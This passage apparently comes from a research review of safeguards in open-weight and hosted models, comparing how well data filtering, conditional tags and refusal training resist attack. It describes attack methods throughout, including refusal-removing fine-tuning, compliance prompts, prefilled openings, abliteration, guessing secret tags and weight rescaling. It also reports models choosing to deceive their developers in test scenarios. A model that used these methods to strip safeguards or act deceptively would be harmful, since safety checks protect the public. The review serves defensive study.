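| Unlearning (RMU) | 0.7 | 1.5 (on top of document filtering) |
| Token removal | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Suppression during pretraining | not tested | 20.4 |

Token removal beat document filtering in both studies, but by much less in the second. The studies differed in classifiers, filtering rates and model sizes, so either figure could be more typical.

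The absolute token counts are more troubling for filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the attacker needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model after document filtering, and 2.09 million after suppression. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million. Part of this difference must come from how the studies define success. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common terms, without learning many medical facts. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* had to raise accuracy on specialised questions about a narrower subject. Comparing methods within one study is therefore safer than comparing token counts across studies.

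Suppression, which uses the unwanted text as a negative example, was the strongest defence in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison. It slowed relearning much more than document filtering did, which raises the question of whether unwanted text should be removed at all. Its advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest models to 20 times in the largest, with little damage to general ability. Korbak and colleagues and Wang and colleagues applied a similar penalty to toxic text. However, Glarou and Jaggi tested only one subject, and all their models eventually relearned it.

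It is also unclear whether larger filtered models are harder to retrain. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining budget to catch up, though the share fell faster with size for unlearned models than for filtered ones. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share increased with size for protein models.

### Attacks on models filtered for harmful text

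These experiments all removed a subject from the training data. Filters for toxic or otherwise harmful text aim instead to change how a model behaves, and O'Brien and colleagues found that they helped much less. They used two 1.7-billion-weight models from *Safety Pretraining*. Maini and colleagues had trained one on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and had taught both to follow instructions.

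The attackers fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 others. On average, the filtered model and its variants resisted this only slightly better than the unfiltered ones. Few-shot attacks, which show the model examples of compliance in the prompt before the request, worked substantially better on the filtered models. Circuit breaking was effective on both. The results agree with Maini and colleagues' own finding that a model trained only on the safest text complied slightly more often after benign fine-tuning.

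The few-shot result is more convincing than the fine-tuning result, because a few examples in a prompt change no weights and so show more directly how likely each model already was to comply. Thousands of fine-tuning examples are enough to teach almost any model to comply, so a long attack could hide a difference in how quickly the two models began to do so. Attacks with one, ten and a hundred examples would have been more sensitive to that difference.

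### The knowledge and propensity hypothesis

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to produce durable safeguards against knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data. They do not expect the same for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can display without precise information. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues both suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this holds only for propensities, since it does not explain why withholding biology worked so well.

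Fine-tuning attacks suggest a possible reason for this. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples made it comply with harmful requests well beyond those ten, because complying is a single habit that applies to any request. Facts such as Deeb and Roger's invented birth years don't generalise in this way, so an attacker has to supply missing knowledge piece by piece.

The evidence that led to the hypothesis is weaker than this reasoning. The biology models were four times the size of the others and had no instruction tuning. The filters also differed, and one test measured factual knowledge while the other mainly measured willingness to cooperate. Any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast.

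Filtering can change a propensity in normal use, as it did with toxicity in Korbak and colleagues' models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI systems from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights, and compared this model with the unfiltered one from *Deep Ignorance*. In scenarios where an AI assistant chooses between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as deceiving its developers, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions from a separate set of sources, the figures were 40% and 22%.

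Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Leaving the data unfiltered and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the total, lowered the rates to 9% and 6%. Much of the benefit remained after preference training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on unfiltered data alone still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that also had the good examples.

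Another model was trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI. After preference training, it was less misaligned than the unfiltered model. This resembles Li and colleagues' result with abusive forum posts.

These findings are consistent with the hypothesis if it concerns only how well a safeguard withstands attack. Tice and colleagues tested models with ordinary questions and ordinary post-training, so their percentages don't show how many fine-tuning examples it would take to reverse the improvement.

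### Unsafe images from safe training data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) separately trained the same image generator, with 1.2 billion weights, on collections in which between 0% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe. Each resulting model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content such as violence, nudity or hate. An automatic judge rated the results.

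| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced the number of unsafe images, but most of them remained. Only about 1% of the images generated from harmless prompts were unsafe, regardless of the training data, so filtering mattered only when users asked for unsafe content.

When the researchers rebuilt the training set using only images that four different judges all considered safe, the rate fell from 16.6% to no lower than 13.6%, so unsafe images that the filter missed don't explain most of it. The training images in these experiments came from other generators, so the researchers also tried real photographs and other web images that had passed the original filter, and the rate rose to 23.1%.

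Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can compose unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. For instance, a model that has learned to draw a crowd, a frightened face and a pointing finger may be able to draw a scene of humiliation. Under the hypothesis, filtering would miss this kind of behaviour.

The results for separate categories fit this explanation even better. Nudity and sexual content responded strongly to the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship with it. A model has to have seen what nudity looks like to generate it, so nudity behaves like knowledge here, whereas hate often depends on how ordinary elements are combined.

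The experiment is limited evidence about language models because the image generator relies on a separate text encoder to turn prompts into numbers. The researchers used a ready-made encoder and did not retrain it. It had its own training data, so filtering the images did not remove unsafe concepts from the whole system. Replacing it with an encoder trained to forget unsafe meanings lowered the 16.6% figure to 9.6%. But the encoder can't be the whole explanation, because erasing the direction that represented unsafe content from the original encoder's output brought no improvement.

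The generator was also not trained to refuse. It draws whatever the prompt describes, so the experiment measures whether it can produce an unsafe image and gives little evidence of whether it is inclined to. On this evidence, the important distinction may be whether a model can build the harmful output from harmless parts. Knowledge and propensity would then illustrate the two cases but would not explain the difference between them.

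Benign fine-tuning made the image models less safe, but not the biology models. After further training on a small set of attractive pictures that all four judges rated safe, the share of unsafe outputs from the model with no unsafe training images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The models trained with unsafe images at the same scale rose by only 4.4 to 6.0 points, but were still less safe. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic. A model that could already produce unsafe images would then produce better ones, whereas fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not give the biology models the facts they lacked.

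### Evidence that would refute the hypothesis

The claim about propensities would be wrong if filtering made a harmful propensity slow to return under fine-tuning. To test this, researchers would need two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data contained the behaviour, with the same safety training afterwards. They could fine-tune both on one demonstration of the behaviour, then two, four and so on. If the unfiltered model became abusive after ten examples and the filtered one only after several thousand, filtering would be protecting against a propensity as it does against knowledge. Tice and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so such an experiment does not require a new pretraining run.

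A negative result would need careful interpretation, because a filter that misses a tenth of the abuse may leave enough for the model to learn from. The researchers would have to repeat the test with stricter filters. If the number of fine-tuning examples needed to restore the behaviour rose steadily as the filter improved, the negative result would be due to the filters rather than the nature of propensities.

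The most direct threat to knowledge filtering would be a filtered model that recovers facts nobody has taught it. Deeb and Roger's test, which uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, could detect this if researchers ran it on a filtered model. Recovering facts that do follow from one another would be a different failure, in which a capable model works out what the developer withheld. Similarly, Rathi and Radford think filtering may stop improving with scale if very large models can learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

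Testing skills such as writing malicious software would help to separate the two explanations. These skills require precise information, so the hypothesis seems to class them as knowledge, but much of that information is ordinary programming that no developer would remove. If filtering slowed the relearning of such a skill as much as it did for biology, that would support the distinction between knowledge and propensity. If filtering hardly slowed relearning, the better predictor would be whether the model can assemble the behaviour from the remaining training data.

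## Open weights, where users choose the tag

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use every attack described so far, separately or together, and can also choose the tag if the model has tags. Wang and colleagues expected conditional training to be weakest in this setting, because attackers could reverse-engineer the control signals. The developers of the downloadable labelled models described below published the labels or the means of producing them, so attackers had little to reverse-engineer.

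### The software around the weights

In a hosted service, the provider's software sets the tag and controls how the model generates text, including through safe decoding methods such as SafeBeam. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains that in the toxicity and personal-data experiments, the software set the probability of both tags to zero so that the models could not generate either.

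Anyone who downloads a model controls all of these protections. They can type the bad tag, let the model generate its own tags, or sample from it in the ordinary way. They can also leave out the good tag, perhaps by accident. Korbak and colleagues' models, which were trained on some untagged text, should then write much like an ordinary pretrained model.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) identify the steps in the usual risk management process that assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. A corrected version of an open-weight model helps only if the people running copies choose to install it. They conclude that an open-weight developer should act on weaker signs of dangerous capability than a closed-model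 developer would.

### Labels in released and hosted models

CTRL, a model from Salesforce Research with 1.63 billion weights, is the clearest early case of users choosing the tag. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on sequences that each began with a control code for the source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon Reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. Salesforce's announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, gives the number of codes as more than 50. When given the horror code and the words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider. With the reviews code and the same words, it wrote a customer's praise for a kitchen knife, with a rating of 4.0.

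Salesforce released the weights, and the paper lists the codes. Before the release, the researchers considered possible misuses and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, to review their plans. They also attached a code of conduct, which they acknowledge has no legal force. These measures did not restrict which of the listed codes users could enter.

No code in CTRL means "bad", so a user who wanted abusive text would have to work out which source to ask for. Keskar and colleagues used the model and Bayes' rule to rank the codes by how probable each one made a given passage. The same calculation on a page of insults would identify the code most likely to produce similar text.

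LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets and models, released three labelled models in May 2023, with 3, 7 and 20 billion weights. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) explains that the labels describe a text's contents in ordinary words and come with a short synopsis. Despite the paper's title, the developers introduced the labels after pretraining, by fine-tuning the models on between 600,000 and 2 million labelled passages.

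In what Rallio calls a toy example, the models produced a helpful chatbot with one set of labels and a very unhelpful one with another, even without instruction tuning. The literal charge against conditional training predicts this result. However, this is a single demonstration with no reported rates, and an unhelpful chatbot is a mild harm.

Rallio presents the user's control as an advantage. Auditors and users can read the labels, whereas companies usually keep their RLHF reward models secret, which makes it hard to argue about the values behind them. A developer who wants users to choose a model's values will see the open tag as the purpose of the method.

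Google used toxicity tags in PaLM 2, a closed model from the same month. Google says the model "has built-in control over toxic generation", but its short description gives no figures. Google ran the model on its own servers, so it could decide whether customers had access to the tags, whereas LAION's users could set the labels themselves.

### Web addresses and scores as labels

More recent work on labelled pretraining often aims instead to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts a document's web address before its text. *Beyond URLs* (2025) compares addresses with other labels and finds that either an address before the text or a coarse quality score after it can improve on standard pretraining. Using both works no better than the address alone. Developers may therefore add labels for reasons unrelated to safety, but the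 labels will still affect what users can prompt the model to produce.

The first of these studies also repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test. When the researchers started the text with the address of English Wikipedia, the model trained on addresses wrote significantly less toxic text. The same address also made an ordinary model less toxic, but by less.

The address of an abusive forum should push both models the other way. A provider can keep a special token out of users' messages, but a web address is made of ordinary characters that people have good reasons to type. Developers can't remove those characters from the vocabulary either.

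*HelpSteer* (2023) used a method called SteerLM to fine-tune Llama 2 70B to write answers that match given numerical scores for attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity. When generating answers, the researchers set toxicity to 0 and most other attributes to 4, but anyone who controls the full prompt can change the toxicity score.

### Deleting the bad tag before release

When Korbak and colleagues presented their work online in 2023, a reader suggested deleting the bad tag from the tokenizer and the weights just before release, so that an attacker would have to rediscover it. Someone else proposed going further and blocking the tag's direction in the model's activations.

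Deleting a tag removes its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Korbak and colleagues' models had the same design as GPT-2 small, which uses 768 numbers for each token, so deletion would remove 768 of 124 million weights. Nobody could use the tag any more, but all the weights trained to predict toxic sentences would remain.

How much deleting the bad tag helps depends on the threshold for applying it. Korbak and colleagues set a strict threshold for toxicity, so the tag is weak evidence of it and an attacker loses little without the tag. Deletion would help more if the developer tagged only toxic sentences, because the tag would then be a much stronger trigger. It would also help more in Lee, Han and Yun's scheme, where the model answers hazardous questions only when the tag is present.

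An attacker could try to learn a replacement for the deleted embedding from examples of abuse, leaving every other weight unchanged. The closest published work, *Optimal Corpus Aware Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2025), has a harmless purpose. It starts with translation models trained on text tagged by source, then freezes every weight except the embedding of the tag for high-quality text and trains that embedding further. This adapts the model to several kinds of test text, so adjusting one embedding can usefully change what a tagged model does. But that tag had never been deleted, and an attacker would have to start without the original embedding. The attacker may not need a tag at all, since a few demonstrations often unlocked the password-locked models.

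Blocking a direction could have a larger effect than deleting a token, as it did with refusals when Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration. Blocking the tag's direction might similarly suppress abuse. However, that direction may matter only in the first few layers, after which the network could represent "this text is abusive" differently. Hostile words in a prompt could produce that later representation without using the tag's direction.

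The developer could try to block the later representation instead. But this might damage the model's ability to recognise abuse, which is one of the main reasons for keeping abusive text in the training data. Users can also switch off a block that is applied while the model runs. A change to the weights would last longer, but fine-tuning might reverse it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of either repair. A relearning test could compare how quickly a tagged model, a copy with the bad tag deleted and a filtered model of the same size become abusive. If the copy became abusive as slowly as the filtered model, deleting the tag would give much more protection than expected from a change to only 768 numbers.

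### Keeping the tag secret

A developer could also release the weights with the bad tag in place and keep the tag secret, but the secret is unlikely to last long. An open-weight model normally comes with a file listing its whole vocabulary, where a special symbol stands out. Even if the developer disguised the symbol, GPT-2's vocabulary has only about 50,000 entries, so a computer could try them all.

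The model would also reveal the tag, because its output will include the tags unless software blocks them. With the strict threshold, the bad tag should come before roughly 95% of sentences.

A password made of several ordinary tokens would be much harder to guess, since four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow more than six billion billion combinations. But keeping the password secret doesn't protect against fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have tried a secret tag in a released model with tags from pretraining, so the password-locked models are the closest test of one.

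### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Two large open-weight models with detailed safety reports, gpt-oss and Beam, rely on filtering and post-training. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for dangerous biological and other weapons-related text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI then post-trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

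Before the release, the researchers simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology by training it on specialist data and teaching it to use a web browser better. The released model had scored zero on one test of long written answers because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above human experts on that test, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

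OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model of its own that it had rated below "High" biological risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained versions did not reach High.

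The trained refusals therefore contributed almost nothing to the case for release, which depended on the model being too limited, even without refusals, to add much to what other models already offered. The same reasoning can't be applied to a more capable model without repeating the test.

The study also gives some evidence about partial filtering. OpenAI had not cut the biology data for o4-mini, which had about the same general ability as gpt-oss. After the same training against refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology, so halving gpt-oss's biology data seems to have had no substantial effect.

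This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter was meant to remove a subject completely. If a fact appears in 20 documents and the developer discards half of them at random, about ten remain. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, so o4-mini is only a rough control. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering's success may depend on its details, which are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much text they removed. They agree with O'Brien and colleagues about knowledge and propensities, but add that filtering has not worked well for very narrow scientific topics.

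### Beam and other models from 2026

Beam, Reflection AI's first open-weight model, has 501 billion weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" material, removed sensitive personal data, and left filters aimed at individual harms for future models. Protection against the misuse of dangerous knowledge therefore depends mostly on post-training.

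For Beam's safety training, a model with access to the company's safety policy wrote example answers with its reasoning. A judge discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A second model rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy, and the training used the results with the policy removed from the prompt. In some examples, the conversation had already turned harmful and the model had to recover. Training on such examples is close to the remedy that Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed for shallow safety training.

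The model then went through reinforcement learning, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. This made it refuse harmful requests more often, but also made it less willing to answer harmless ones. The last stage merged this model with a more capable one by distillation, which restored most of the lost willingness to answer harmless requests but undid about half of the increase in refusals of harmful ones. In the company's own tests, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

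Beam's biology knowledge is strong, but its refusals are less reliable. It scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models. A score of 31% beats the typical expert biologist on questions from their own field. On a separate set of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, behind Muse Glimmer at 77.1% and slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120b at 61.3%. The other ten models refused 35.9% or less.

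Beam's refusals in conversation also didn't carry over to every kind of task. When it worked as an agent with software tools and was asked to disguise DNA sequences from safety screening, it never refused. It was not very good at the task, scoring 27.9% on average.

These biology tests measured Beam as its developer trained it, so the 61% is more relevant for someone who has removed the refusals. Reflection AI bases its approval on marginal risk, meaning the harm that Beam adds to what comparable open-weight models already make possible, and rates that harm as immaterial. OpenAI used a similar comparison for gpt-oss, alongside a fixed threshold. Under a purely marginal standard, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of small, individually acceptable steps could lead to models that nobody would have approved at the start.

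### A challenge to filtering for open weights

Filtering looks like the most promising of the three approaches for dangerous knowledge in open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the best unlearning methods designed to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. But an October 2026 study questions how much of the filtered models' resistance is real.

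*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that different weights can produce identical answers. For example, if one part of a network doubles a number and the next part halves it, the output stays the same. But fine-tuning acts on the weights, so two versions of a model that give the same answers may learn at very different speeds. An attacker can change the scale of some weights before fine-tuning, with almost no effort and without any data.

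The researchers tried this on the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on the WMDP biology benchmark, with these average results over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
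| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed the whole gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model look about as resistant as the filtered one, though an attacker could reverse the rescaling just as easily. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to make a model resist tampering.

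The figures don't fully support that conclusion. A model can do well on training questions by memorising them, so the other questions are a better test, and on those rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap. The comparison also used a helpful rescaling for the filtered model but none for the faster unfiltered model. A fairer test would search for the best rescaling of each. The attack lasted only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study.

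Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, so the result does not suggest that the filtered model had it all along. The new study proves mathematically that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. A model may contain nothing about a subject and still be able to learn it quickly. Claims about the number of steps an attacker needs should therefore allow for an attacker who prepares the weights first.

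### How common modified models are

People remove safeguards from open-weight models on a large scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for versions whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. It found 3,471 such versions published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that can run on ordinary computers.

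Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a tool that appeared in late 2025 reduced the work to a single command. About 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

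An earlier paper, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 such models among more than 700,000, or under 2%. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few very popular models raise that average, and one person or program can download a model many times, so the number of users must be much smaller. The two counts used different search methods, so they do not establish a trend.

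Most of these downloads are probably unrelated to serious harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended the modified models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking, or specifically to exploit the missing safeguards. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses, and general chatbots were the largest group.

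Once one person removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and shares the result, anyone else can download it. Copies also spread to other accounts and sites, so deleting the original achieves little. A safeguard that takes a specialist a week to remove therefore protects the public for about a week, unless the specialist keeps the result private.

### The three approaches under four kinds of access

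The table below summarises the evidence for four kinds of attacker. The first can only chat, and the second controls the full prompt, including any tag and the start of the model's answer. The third can fine-tune the model, and the fourth can also give it outside information, such as a scientific paper or a web browser.

"Measured" means researchers ran such an attack on a model trained that way. "Inferred" means the answer comes from theory or from similar models. The measured results come from models of very different sizes, so they are a poor basis for ranking the approaches. The gpt-oss results reflect some data filtering as well as preference training.

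| Access | Data filtering | Conditional training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Measured: small models were about as hard to provoke into toxicity as with conditional training | Measured: small models were much less toxic than with ordinary pretraining, but some prompts still worked | Measured: a universal jailbreak cost from $58 to an estimated $14,000 or more, with extra filters on some systems |
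| Full prompt | Measured: examples of compliance worked well, and so did supplying the missing biology | Inferred: the bad tag brings back the behaviour if the developer tagged only harmful text | Measured: a five-token opening worked on 42% of requests to Llama 2, and on 2.8% after deeper training |
| Fine-tuning | Measured: biology returned slowly, though rescaling narrows the gap, and compliance returned almost as easily as without filtering | Inferred: a few examples are probably enough, perhaps a few times more if the tags were there from the start | Measured: ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and refusals by gpt-oss fell to nearly 0% |
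| Fine-tuning plus outside information | Measured: no model withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the relevant abstract | Untested | Measured: gpt-oss, retrained and with a browser, came close to o3 in biology |
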